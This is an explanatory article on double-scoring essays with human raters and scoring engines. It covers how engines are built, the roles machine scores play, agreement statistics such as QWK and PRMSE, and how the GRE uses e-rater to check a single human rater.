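# Human and Machine Double-Scoring of Essays in High-Stakes Testing

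## How essays are scored and what a machine score is used for

In double-scoring, two readers score the same essay without seeing each other's scores. At first both readers were people. Since 1999 some large testing programs have replaced one of them with a scoring engine, software that assigns an essay a score, and a few programs now let the engine score most essays with no person involved. The engine's accuracy matters in all of these arrangements, but so does how the program uses the machine score. A score that can only trigger another human reading carries less risk for the test taker than one that is reported directly.

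The practice is used mainly in high-stakes tests. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, an overview for the testing organization ETS, defines a high-stakes decision as one that rests partly on test results and has significant consequences for a person, group or institution. Zhang's examples are college admission, graduation and sanctions against schools. High-stakes tests include the GRE, which ETS runs for applicants to graduate school, the GMAT, for applicants to business school, and many of the tests that US states give in their schools.

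### Rubrics, raters and the second reading

A rater is a trained person who scores essays against a rubric, the written description of what an essay must do to earn each score. With a holistic rubric, raters give the whole essay one score, as GMAT raters do on a scale from 0 to 6. With other rubrics, they give separate scores for different qualities. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education has its scorers give a tenth-grader's essay one score from 1 to 5 for the development of ideas and another from 1 to 3 for the conventions of standard English.

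*Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes how raters are usually trained. They first study sample essays that already have scores and learn the reasons for them. They then score more samples whose scores experts have already agreed on, and discuss any differences. Finally, each rater takes a calibration test alone. Raters who fall short of the required agreement are retrained and can try once more, but if they fail again, they cannot score during that shift. Those who pass must calibrate again at the start of every shift.

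A state program may need thousands of raters, and Palermo (2022) notes that they sometimes award higher or lower scores than the criteria warrant. Zhang lists the habits behind such errors. Some raters are consistently severe or lenient, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some let one striking feature influence their judgment of the whole essay. Raters' standards also shift over time, which is called rater drift. If only one rater reads an essay, any such error fully affects the test taker's score. According to Zhang, this is why admissions and licensing programs typically use more than one rater per essay and resolve discrepancies between their scores. This process, called adjudication, usually involves one more human reading, and the gap between scores that triggers it is called the discrepancy threshold.

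Trained raters agree more often on some tests than on others, so the standard "as good as a human rater" varies from test to test. Rudner, Garcia and Welch (2005), in *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System*, compared pairs of human scores on about 500 GMAT essays for each of six prompts (a prompt is the question the essay answers). The two scores matched exactly for 54 to 62 percent of essays, depending on the prompt, and differed by more than a point for about 4 percent. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), two raters scored narratives by sixth- to eighth-graders from 0 to 4 and matched exactly about 91 percent of the time. McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, warn that exact agreement depends heavily on the number of score points and on how the scores cluster. Still,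 it seems doubtful that a scale two points shorter accounts for the whole difference.

The second reading is also expensive. Zhang reports that more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and wrote over 1.3 million essays. Having two people read each essay would require more than 2.6 million readings in a year.

### How engines are built

Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer (2020), in *Digital Module 18*, define automated scoring as the use of computer algorithms to score open-ended answers "by mimicking human scoring", and they attribute its spread to speed and cost. McCaffrey and colleagues divide the process into two steps. One algorithm extracts measurements, called features, from the essay, and a second turns the features into a score. Developers tune the second step until its output is as close as possible to the scores human raters gave a training set of essays.

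The first such engine shows the steps plainly. Ellis Page, in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, started with 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, each judged independently by at least four teachers. What teachers care about, such as aptness of word choice, Page called a "trin", for intrinsic variable. A computer of the 1960s could not measure trins. It could count things that tend to go with them, such as the proportion of uncommon words, and Page called these approximations "proxes". Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, a program counted 30 proxes in each, and a regression found the weights. In its simplest form the fitted formula is

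predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀x₃₀

where each x is a prox and each b a weight. The regression picks the weights that make the squared differences between predicted and human scores, added up over all the training essays, as small as possible.

Page's predictions correlated at .71 with the teachers' pooled judgment. The proxes most closely tied to that judgment were the variation in word length (.53), average word length (.51) and the number of very common words (−.48). Commas predicted it better than essay length did. Page then fitted weights on one set of essays, applied them to 138 essays by other students, and printed the correlations among five judges (four teachers and the computer) under the heading "Which one is the computer?" All the correlations were between .44 and .61, and nothing in the table identified the computer. Yet the program largely ignored word order. It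 had matched the teachers' scores by a method no teacher would use, and the use of proxes in place of trins has been a concern in essay scoring ever since.

Later feature-based engines use much the same method with better measures. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) describes a version of e-rater, the ETS engine, that used 11 features. Nine cover writing quality, including grammar, organization and development, and two cover vocabulary specific to the prompt. The weights again come from regression. IntelliMetric, a commercial rival from Vantage Learning, tags more than 500 features and combines the predictions of several models. For the GMAT evaluation, Vantage built a separate model for each prompt from about 270 human-scored essays, whereas ETS can fit one generic e-rater model and use it across prompts.

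A large language model (LLM), a general AI model that produces text, can score essays without anyone choosing features by hand. One method is to give the model the rubric and the essay and ask for a score. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) tests models this way, without training them on human scores, and uses those scores only to evaluate the results. The other method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on essays that humans have scored, so the human score is again the target.

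Fine-tuning has tended to give closer agreement. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Gayed on 480 essays from the TOEFL, the ETS test of English. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalizes gaps between scores by their square. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached 0.78 and clearly beat the more capable GPT-4 working from instructions alone. Both models are now several generations old, so the result is better evidence of the value of training on human scores than of what a current model can do.

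Feature-based engines and LLMs have different weaknesses. With a feature-based engine, anyone who has the formula can see how much each feature counts, and the same essay gets the same score until someone changes the model. But Zhang wrote in 2013 that engines could not directly assess argument or critical thinking, or judge whether a claim was true. LLMs can assess more of an essay's content. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a study of trial exams from two full national cohorts in Estonia, automated scores on the official rubric tended to fall within the range of the human panel's. However, an LLM has no short list of weights to inspect, and its behavior can change when the vendor updates it. *Investigating first-language bias* describes a study in which GPT-4's correlation with human scores declined between two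 dates, possibly because of such an update.

### From 1964 to the state tests

- **1964:** In December Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut, with money from the College Entrance Examination Board and the US Office of Education to follow.
- **1995:** Page, by then a professor at Duke University, was still working on the program, and Viadero (1995), in *Making the Grade*, traced the idea to the boxes of student papers that filled Page's weekends as an English teacher in the early 1950s.
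- **1999:** The GMAT adopted e-rater and became the first large-scale test to use automated essay scoring, with one person and the engine scoring each essay, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *E-rater essay scorer gets test run with GMAT* (1999) explained to applicants.
- **2003:** Pennsylvania was to use IntelliMetric on its mandatory state test, according to reports that Williamson (2024) mentions.
- **2006:** The GMAT moved from e-rater to IntelliMetric under a new contract.
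- **2008:** ETS put e-rater to work on GRE essays alongside human raters.
- **2013:** Two federally supported groups of states, PARCC and Smarter Balanced, were planning automated scoring for the shared tests they would launch the next year.

### Five roles for a machine score

An engine's output can enter a testing program in five ways.

When the machine score is a **check score**, the testing program uses it only to decide whether a second person must read the essay. If the machine score is close enough to the first rater's score, the rater's score stands. Otherwise, a second person reads the essay. Either way, the program reports only human scores. The GRE works this way.

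A **contributory score** is a machine score that counts toward the reported score, usually averaged with a human score. The testing program can set the weights, and another rater still scores the essay if the two scores differ widely. Zhang gives the TOEFL as an example.

In **machine-first scoring**, which Texas uses for its state tests, the engine scores every essay and humans score only some. Humans score a sample for quality control, plus the essays sent to them under a set of rules called routing.

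When the machine score is the **sole score**, no human rating counts toward any reported result, although people may still rate a sample of essays to monitor the engine.

Grading tools for teachers usually present the machine score as a **suggested grade**, which the teacher sees before deciding and then accepts or changes.

Suppose a program scores essays from 0 to 6 and treats a gap of more than one point between two scores as a discrepancy. Rater A, who sees no other score, would give a particular essay a 3. The engine gives it a 5. Rater B would give it a 4 if asked to score it.

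| Role of the machine score | What happens | Reported score | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check score | The two-point gap brings in Rater B, and the program averages the two human scores | 3.5 | Raters A and B |
| Contributory score | The gap brings in Rater B, and the program averages all three scores | 4 | Both raters and the engine |
| Machine-first scoring | The engine's score stands unless routing sends the essay to Rater A, whose score then replaces it | 5, or 3 if routed | The engine, or Rater A if routed |
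| Sole score | The engine's score stands | 5 | The engine |
| Suggested grade | Rater A, now the teacher, sees the 5 and then enters a grade | Whatever A enters | Rater A, after seeing the 5 |

The same engine and the same essay can yield any score from 3 to 5. The last row is less safe than it looks, because a teacher who would have given a 3 may well enter a 4 or 5 when a 5 is already on the screen. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

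Most essays never trigger the threshold, and for these the difference between a check score and a contributory score is easy to miss. If the engine had given a 4, the check-score program would report Rater A's 3, and the contributory program would report 3.5. The field's terminology adds to the confusion. Rudner and colleagues call the GMAT engine a check on the human rater, but its score is contributory, because the procedure Siegert and Guo describe in *Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment* averages the two ratings of each essay, one of which may come from the engine.

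McCaffrey and colleagues would choose the engine's role based on the strength of the evidence for it. When the evidence is good, they prefer a contributory score, because a human and a machine score combined tend to be more reliable than a human score with a machine check. When the evidence is less clear, a check score can still catch some poor human ratings, and when it is weak, they would leave the engine out. A human rater can also compensate for an engine's known weaknesses. Rudner and colleagues could tolerate IntelliMetric's trouble with off-topic essays because a human would read every essay.

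Opinion on using a machine score as the only score has softened somewhat. Zhang recommended limiting this to low-stakes uses, such as practice tests, until engines were reasonably transparent, were supported by broad evidence and had controls to catch aberrant scores before reporting. Eight years later, McCaffrey and colleagues considered it acceptable wherever the evidence supports it and people are unlikely to mistake the scores for human ones. They also called for a tested way to detect atypical essays, which a human rater might notice but a standard scoring model might not flag.

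### Two senses of independence

Programs often describe the human and machine scores as independent, which can mean two things. *Procedural* independence means that each score was assigned without access to the other, which a program can guarantee by hiding the scores. *Statistical* independence means that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, so knowing that one score is too high gives no hint about the error in the other. Hiding the scores cannot guarantee statistical independence.

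An engine fitted to human scores can easily have the first without the second. Suppose that a program's raters, as a group, give long essays half a point more than the rubric warrants. The regression will find that length predicts the human score and give it a weight to match. Rater and engine then score a long essay without any contact, they agree, and both are half a point too high. In symbols, write T for the score the essay deserves, s for the error that all the raters share, e for the individual rater's own error and m for whatever error is peculiar to the engine:

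human score = T + s + e

machine score = T + s + m

The gap between the two scores is e − m. The shared error s cancels out, so no discrepancy threshold, however tight, can catch it. Real engines reproduce s only as far as their features allow, but the effect is in the same direction. Rudner and colleagues describe the GMAT engine as an amalgamation of all the raters who scored the prompt. This captures both its strength and its weakness, because fitting to many raters averages out their individual slips but keeps what they have in common, including their shared errors.

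Two human raters go through the same training, and McClellan points out that they too can agree and both be wrong in the same way. The engine adds m. McCaffrey and colleagues explain that if a program assigns raters to essays at random, the difference between two raters' scores can correlate with test takers' characteristics only by chance. The difference between a rater's score and an engine's can correlate with those characteristics systematically, because the engine may consistently misjudge a certain kind of writing.

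Averaging two readers' scores also helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors have the same variance σ² and correlate at ρ, the error in the average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. A second reading therefore cuts the error variance in half when the errors are uncorrelated, by a quarter when the correlation is .5, and not at all when it is 1.

An LLM that scores from the rubric alone, without being fitted to the program's own raters, need not inherit their particular habits. This is an advantage in a second reader, but a limited one, because LLMs are trained on human writing and may well share some human preferences, such as for length or polish. They can also have biases of their own. Testing programs need to measure, for each test, whether the LLM's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors.

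## Testing a scoring engine against human raters

To test a scoring engine, a testing program gives it essays that people have already scored and measures how closely the two sets of scores agree. The result depends heavily on which statistic the program uses and on how good the human scores are.

### Held-out essays and two human scores

Developers must test the engine on essays that played no part in building it. A model with many adjustable weights can fit the quirks of its training essays, including individual raters' mistakes, and it will then agree better with those scores than with new ones. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, reports that the contractor fitted its scoring models on 70 percent of the human-scored responses, used another 15 percent for the step that combines the models'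 outputs, and kept the last 15 percent for evaluation. The contractor divided the responses so that each set had the same mix of high and low scores.

Held-out essays are good evidence only of how well an engine scores similar essays. If they all answer one prompt, they provide little evidence of how well it will score essays on the next. This matters when a program chooses how general its models should be. In *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) built and evaluated models for single prompts, generic models that cover many prompts, and generic models with a separate baseline for each prompt.

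Two raters also need to score at least some of the test essays independently, because their agreement with each other is the benchmark for the engine. On the GMAT prompts that Rudner and colleagues studied, two human scores matched exactly on at most 62 percent of essays, so it would be odd to reject an engine for matching a rater on only 60 percent. The raters must not see the engine's score either. Texas withholds it from its raters to keep the comparison fair.

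Two smaller choices can make an engine look better. Texas measures human agreement by comparing two raters' individual scores, but it compares the engine with the final human score, which an expert settles when the raters disagree. The final score should contain less error, which makes it easier for the engine to match. Texas also removes responses that the engine or the raters flagged as unscorable, such as blank or off-topic ones, before it calculates agreement. This is reasonable for testing how well the engine applies the rubric, but the resulting figures describe only ordinary essays.

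### Agreement statistics

Suppose a rater and an engine each score 100 essays from 1 to 3, with these results:

| | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 | Engine gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater gives 1** | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| **Rater gives 2** | 5 | 45 | 5 | 55 |
| **Rater gives 3** | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| **Total** | 20 | 55 | 25 | 100 |

**Exact agreement** is the share of essays with identical scores, here (15 + 45 + 20)/100, or 80 percent. **Adjacent agreement** is the share with scores no more than one point apart, here 100 percent. (Some programs count only the essays that are exactly one point apart, which would be 20 percent.)

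High exact and adjacent agreement are easy to achieve on a short scale. An engine that gave every essay a 2, regardless of its content, would have 55 percent exact agreement and 100 percent adjacent agreement.

**Kappa** corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the engine assigned its 20 ones, 55 twos and 25 threes at random, it would match the rater on a proportion of 0.20² + 0.55² + 0.25² = 0.405 of the essays. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.405)/(1 − 0.405), or about 0.66. For the engine that always gives a 2, chance agreement is 0.55, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

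Kappa treats every disagreement alike, although giving a 3 to an essay that deserves a 1 is much worse than giving it a 2. **Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK)** squares the gap between the two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap observed)/(average squared gap expected by chance)

In the example, the engine's score differs from the human's by one point on 20 essays and never by two, so the observed average squared difference is 0.20. If the engine's scores were shuffled, an average of 49.5 essays would differ by one point and 10 by two points, for an average squared difference of (49.5 × 1 + 10 × 4)/100 = 0.895. QWK is 1 − 0.20/0.895, or about 0.78. The engine that always gives a 2 again scores 0, because shuffling identical scores changes nothing.

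QWK can still miss a general shift in severity. Suppose the engine again matches the rater on 80 essays, but all 20 misses are now too low: ten essays that the rater gave a 2 get a 1, and ten that the rater gave a 3 get a 2. QWK is still 0.78, although the average engine score has fallen from 2.05 to 1.85. The **standardized mean difference (SMD)** picks this up:

SMD = (average engine score − average human score)/standard deviation of the scores

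The human scores have a standard deviation of 0.67, so the SMD is −0.20/0.67, or about −0.30. (Some programs divide by the human standard deviation, as here, and others by a pooled value for both sets of scores. The difference is usually small.)

| Engine | Exact | Adjacent | Kappa | QWK | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses equally in both directions | 80% | 100% | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Misses only downward | 80% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.78 | −0.30 |
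| Always gives a 2 | 55% | 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |

Many studies report a correlation instead of QWK. Correlation measures whether the engine and the rater put the essays in a similar order, and it doesn't change if one of them scores consistently higher than the other. An engine that scored every essay one point lower than the rater would have a correlation of 1.

### The customary limits

Most programs judge these statistics against limits from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*:

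- QWK between engine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters.
- The SMD should be no larger than 0.15 in either direction.

The first limit excludes engines whose scores carry too little information about the essays. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains that 0.70 was chosen because an engine with that correlation accounts for roughly half the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49). This cutoff is a convention, and accounting for half the variance has no special significance.

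The second limit is for tests whose raters are very consistent. If two raters reach a QWK of 0.90, an engine at 0.72 clears the first limit but would be a poor substitute for either rater. The third limit is meant to exclude an engine that is more severe or more lenient than the raters overall. It can miss an engine that is too severe with one group and too lenient with another, because the two errors can cancel out in the average.

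A program needs all three limits, as the made-up engines show. The engine that always gives a 2 easily passes the SMD limit but fails on QWK. The engine that errs only by scoring too low passes the 0.70 limit but has twice the permitted SMD.

Programs adapt the limits to their own tests. For single rubric scores, the Texas Education Agency also requires exact agreement to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the human-human rate, a rule it takes from the PARCC group of states. An essay's total on each part of the rubric is the sum of two ratings, so there is no second human total to compare it with, and the state applies only the 0.70 and SMD limits to these totals.

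### When the human scores are noisy

Rater error lowers the agreement that any engine can reach. Let R be the average score that an essay would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. One rater's score is R plus some random error. If the engine's errors are unrelated to that random error, then

correlation of engine with one rater = correlation of engine with R × √(correlation between two raters)

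If raters correlated at 0.65 with each other, even an engine that predicted R perfectly would correlate at √0.65, or 0.81, with a single rater. If they correlated below 0.49, no engine could reach 0.70. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) report in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* that rater correlations in one widely used public collection of student essays range from 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the prompt. An engine could therefore correlate with a single rater at most at 0.79 on the prompt where raters agreed least and 0.92 on the prompt where they agreed most.

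Loukina and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation, so they would know the correct scores. They generated true scores for 10,000 imaginary responses, then added random errors to create 200 raters of varying quality and 25 engines. They compared one set of scores from a good engine with the average scores of different pairs of raters. The correlation was 0.69 with the least consistent raters and 0.86 with the most consistent. A testing program with a minimum of 0.70 might have rejected the engine in the first case and adopted it in the second, although only the raters had changed.

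Comparing the result with human-human agreement does not solve the problem. The poor raters correlated at 0.40 with each other, so the engine seemed to outperform them by nearly 0.30. The good raters correlated at 0.80, which reduced the engine's apparent advantage to about 0.06. The limit on how far engine-human agreement may fall below human-human agreement is therefore easiest to meet where the human scores are worst. When Loukina and colleagues tested different engines against different pairs of raters and ranked them by this drop, some nearly perfect engines ranked below mediocre ones.

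One remedy is to have many people score each test essay. In the simulation, the estimates approached the engine's true performance as the number of raters grew toward 50, but few programs could pay for that. The remedy that Loukina and colleagues recommend is a statistic called the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which compares the engine with R instead of with any one rater:

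PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between engine and R)/(variance of R)

A value of 1 means the engine predicts R perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the average score. Nobody can observe R, but if two people score some of the essays, a program can estimate the error in the ratings and subtract it from both the numerator and the denominator.

In the first example above, the average squared gap between engine and rater was 0.200, and the human scores had a variance of 0.448. If two raters correlate at 0.80, a fifth of that variance, 0.090, is rater error. Subtracting the error from both figures leaves 0.110 and 0.358, and PRMSE is one minus their ratio, or 0.69. If the raters correlate at only 0.70, the error is 0.134, the ratio is 0.066/0.313, and PRMSE rises to 0.79. The scores are the same in both cases, but PRMSE is higher in the second because more of the disagreement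 is attributed to rater error.

To study how high PRMSE should be, Casabianca and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a good engine's scores. They used one writing question from an English test for schoolchildren, with 11,532 test takers, and the original machine scores had a PRMSE of 0.986. In a shortened version of the test, the noisiest scores (PRMSE 0.46) put about 10 percent of students in a different performance level from the one human scoring gave them, compared with about 1 percent for the original machine scores. The researchers suggest 0.70 as a minimum unless a program has other evidence for the scores. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would consider how much the question counts toward the total and the stakes for the test taker. This guidance is sensible, but it rests on a single question scored from 0 to 2, and a long essay that makes up a whole writing score would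 probably need a higher minimum.

They also mention a question with a QWK of 0.86, an SMD of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25, and they take it as a sign that limits for one statistic do not carry over to another. That is true in general, but this gap is too large for the formulas to produce from one set of scores. The accuracy of PRMSE depends on an estimate of rater error, which is based on the few responses with two ratings. An unreliable estimate seems a more likely cause of the gap.

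Nor does it correct for errors that the raters share, because R contains those errors too.

### How well large language models agree with raters

Most published tests of LLMs as scorers report the same statistics, but their results vary widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies published between January 2022 and August 2025. They recorded QWK for 38 of the studies, with values from 0.00 to 0.97. Most were above 0.30, but many were below 0.70. For another 22 studies they recorded correlations, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.91.

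The results also varied within studies. In one, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the set of essays. Li and colleagues decided against calculating an overall average, which would have been hard to interpret. The studies covered schoolchildren and postgraduates, first and second languages, and general writing as well as physics essays. Only some gave the model a detailed rubric and sample essays, which tended to go with higher agreement. Some reported only their best result. Low agreement may also have reflected poor human ratings, for the reasons above.

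Li and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show that LLMs agree with raters well enough for essay scoring in general. The models studied most often, GPT-4 (32 studies) and GPT-3.5 (22), are now outdated, so the synthesis is a poor guide to current LLMs, which may score better. Its more lasting lesson is that a result for one combination of model, instructions, rubric and test takers is weak evidence about another, so a program has to run its own test.

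*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which shows how much the performance of newer models depends on the set-up. The experiment used 631 short German responses by university students to tasks in economics and medicine. Between two and five trained people had rated each response on criteria such as whether it reached a clear conclusion or named the most likely diagnosis. Most criteria were yes-or-no questions. The researchers tested 15 LLMs with many different sets of instructions, for 523 configurations in all.

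One study had no agreed correct score for each response, so it tested whether an LLM could take a rater's place. It first measured agreement among the human raters using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works with any number of raters. It then replaced one rater with an LLM and recalculated alpha. On 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one LLM configuration could replace at least one rater without lowering agreement. A second test, which compares how well the LLM and each rater match the remaining raters, gave a similar count of 90.

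Baumartz and colleagues acknowledge that these are best cases. Of all the combinations they tried, only 14.6 percent kept agreement at or above its original level. The best configuration differed from one criterion to the next, and the "ensemble" in the title largely means using different models and instructions for different criteria. The researchers also chose the best configurations using the same responses on which they reported the results. With about 50 configurations per task and several raters to replace, some would probably have done well by luck. A testing program would need to choose its configuration on one set of responses and confirm it on another, as with an older engine.

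The human benchmark was also often low. Only 5 of the 31 economics criteria reached tentatively acceptable agreement among the raters, compared with 32 of the 72 in medicine. On one criterion, whether the response reached a conclusion, alpha was 0.035, barely better than chance. When human agreement is this low, replacing a rater without lowering it further is not much of an achievement. However, data-protection rules limited the team to models it could run on its own computers, so the strongest commercial models may well do better.

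### Is agreement enough?

All of these statistics measure whether an engine gives the scores that raters would give. They don't measure validity, which is whether a score measures what the test is supposed to measure. Critics of automated scoring have long argued that testing programs confuse agreement with validity. An engine can match human scores by measuring things that merely accompany good writing, as Page's first scoring program did with its proxes.

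Barkaoui and Woodworth object that an engine may judge writing by different criteria from a human rater, or give the same criteria different weights. They consider the difference important enough to call the marks people give "ratings" and those an engine gives "scores". In practice, the features an engine measures as substitutes for quality may work well on the test essays but fail later, when students start to write differently.

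LLMs seem to offer a way to check this, because they can explain their scores. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven LLMs score 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese, and explain each score. The LLMs' agreement with two certified raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.44 to 0.90 depending on the model and the rater. The two raters' agreement with each other was 0.87. The study then converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the LLMs' explanations were to one rater's.

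Hua and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the explanations were more alike when the scores matched. For six of the seven models, average similarity was slightly higher when the model and the rater were one point apart than when they agreed, although for one of the six this rests on a single email. Four models were sometimes two points away from the rater, and for each of them average similarity was lower in those cases than when the scores matched, though the difference was negligible for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o agreed best with this rater's scores (QWK 0.86), but its explanations were less similar to the rater's (0.45 on matching scores) than those of OpenAI's o1 (0.60), whose QWK was only 0.66.

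Thirty emails and one rater's explanations are thin evidence. Similar wording is also a crude sign of similar reasoning, and an LLM's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the score. But the study gives no reason to assume that a model that gives the same scores as a rater does so for the same reasons.

Defenders of automated scoring can reply that the field's main framework, by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, treats agreement as only one of five kinds of evidence a program should provide. Under it, a program should also show that what the engine can score fits the purpose of the test, that its scores relate as expected to independent measures, that they generalize across tasks and versions of the test, and that using them has acceptable consequences for test takers overall and for subgroups. Rotou and Rupp (2020), in *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice*, likewise tie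 the evaluation to the engine's purpose, the design of the test and the quality of the human scores. The National Assessment Program's *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, a report on Australia's national school tests, says that much of the dispute lacks a clear definition of what the writing test is meant to measure. Without that definition, neither side can show that an engine measures the wrong thing.

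Casabianca and colleagues explain that if a program has good evidence that its human scores are valid, and the engine predicts those scores almost perfectly, that evidence also supports the engine's scores. The weaker the prediction, the less support the evidence provides, because more of the machine score comes from something the raters did not respond to. Below a PRMSE of 0.70, they would want separate evidence for the machine scores, such as correlations with an outside measure of the same skill.

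This seems to be the right way to settle the dispute, and it concedes much to the critics. Agreement is a fair first test for any engine meant to replace a rater, and the raters' credibility does not extend to an engine that fails it. But the scores from an engine that passes are at best as valid as the human scores, and many programs know less about that validity than about their agreement rates. The same reasoning applies to an engine that is better than the raters. As Baumartz and colleagues point out, replacing a mistaken rater with a more accurate LLM can lower agreement if the other raters make the same mistake. To detect such an improvement, a program would need evidence other than the ratings, such as how well each set of scores predicts the same students' later writing.

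## Using the engine to check a single human rater

An engine that agrees well with human raters can replace many second readings even if its score never counts toward the result. The GRE is the best-documented case. In 2008 ETS stopped having two people read every essay and began using e-rater to pick out those that needed a second rater.

### The GRE procedure

Under the old system, ETS averaged two raters' scores unless they were more than a point apart, in which case a third person read the essay. Wendler and Bridgeman describe the procedure that replaced it:

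1. One rater scores the essay on a six-point scale.
2. E-rater scores the same essay in the background, where the rater can't see the result. Its score can fall between whole points, such as 4.3.
3. If the two scores are no more than 0.5 apart, the rater's score stands.
4. If the gap is larger, a second rater reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores.
5. If those two raters are more than a point apart, ETS obtains another human score.

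Some ETS accounts give a different version of the rule, in which a second rater reads the essay unless the first rater's score exactly matches the *rounded* e-rater score. The two versions are almost the same, because raters give whole points and an e-rater score that rounds to 4 lies within half a point of 4.

A hypothetical test taker writes two essays, as everyone did until September 2023. On the first essay, the rater gives a 4 and e-rater gives 4.3. The gap is only 0.3, so the essay's score is 4 and nobody else reads it. On the second, the rater again gives a 4, but e-rater gives 3.2. The gap is 0.8, so a second rater reads the essay and gives a 3. The essay's score is 3.5, the average of the two human ratings. E-rater's score isn't included in that average, so the result would have been the same if e-rater had given 2.5 or 5.1.

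ETS then averaged the two essay scores and rounded up to the next half point. Here 4 and 3.5 average to 3.75, so the reported score is 4.0, the same as it would have been without the extra reading.

The example also shows that adjudication may correct only part of an error. If the second essay deserved a 3, the first rater's extra point still adds half a point to the essay's score. Bigger errors can be corrected more fully. If the first rater had given a 5 and the second a 3, a third rater would have read the essay. Under the rule ETS used with all-human scoring, only the two closest scores would then have counted.

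The GRE has had only one essay since September 22, 2023, according to ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025), which makes the check more important. ETS had found years earlier that one prompt and one reader do not produce reliable scores, and its remedy was to use at least two of each. With a single essay, there is no second piece of writing to reduce the effect of a rater's mistake that e-rater fails to flag.

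### The studies behind it

Brent Bridgeman, an ETS researcher, proposed the design in 2004, partly to answer critics. An engine might score clever nonsense too high or an unconventional but brilliant essay too low, but a human reader would guard against both errors. A large gap between the human and machine scores could also reveal a lapse by the rater, for example from fatigue.

Bridgeman tested the idea on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. The target was each person's score from one sitting, based on at least four human readings. Bridgeman scored the other sitting in four ways and counted how often each result came close to the target.

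| Scoring of each essay | Within half a point of the target | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One rater, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two raters | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One rater combined with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

On the stricter measure, dropping the second rater lowered the result by 3.7 percentage points, and the check restored 2.6 of them. People write better on some days than on others, so no method could have come near 100 percent, but this affects all four rows.

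The test has one weakness that favors the engine. If raters and e-rater both overrate long essays, someone who writes at length on both occasions gets two inflated scores, and the match between them appears in the table as accuracy.

The evaluation that set the threshold was much larger. Ramineni and colleagues used more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007, each with two human scores, to test whether e-rater could replace one of the two raters. The GRE's writing section then had two equal parts, an "issue" essay, in which the test taker takes a position on a general claim, and an "argument" essay, which criticizes someone else's reasoning. On issue essays, the correlation between e-rater and a human rater was on average 0.06 higher than the correlation between two human raters. Argument essays were harder for e-rater. With one generic model for all prompts, its average score differed from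 the raters' by more than the customary limit of 0.15 standard deviations on 37 of the 139 argument prompts.

E-rater's average scores also differed substantially from the human raters' for a few groups of test takers. The evaluation therefore recommended the more cautious role, in which e-rater only checks the human rater's score. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) later investigated these differences in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*.

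The researchers simulated how check scoring would affect reported scores. Writing scores had a correlation of 0.62 with GRE Verbal scores under both check scoring and all-human scoring. Their correlation with undergraduate grades was 0.22 under check scoring and 0.20 under all-human scoring. The difference is too small to show that check scoring is better, but there is no sign that having only one person read many of the essays made the scores worse.

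After ETS revised the GRE in 2011, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise for the new test in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*. They first confirmed that the human scores were consistent enough to build models on, then compared eight kinds of e-rater model for each type of essay. A generic model was a good alternative to the more specialized ones. With a generic model, a program with a large pool of prompts can introduce a new prompt without first collecting essays to train a model for it. A trial on test takers from spring 2012 also supported using the generic model.

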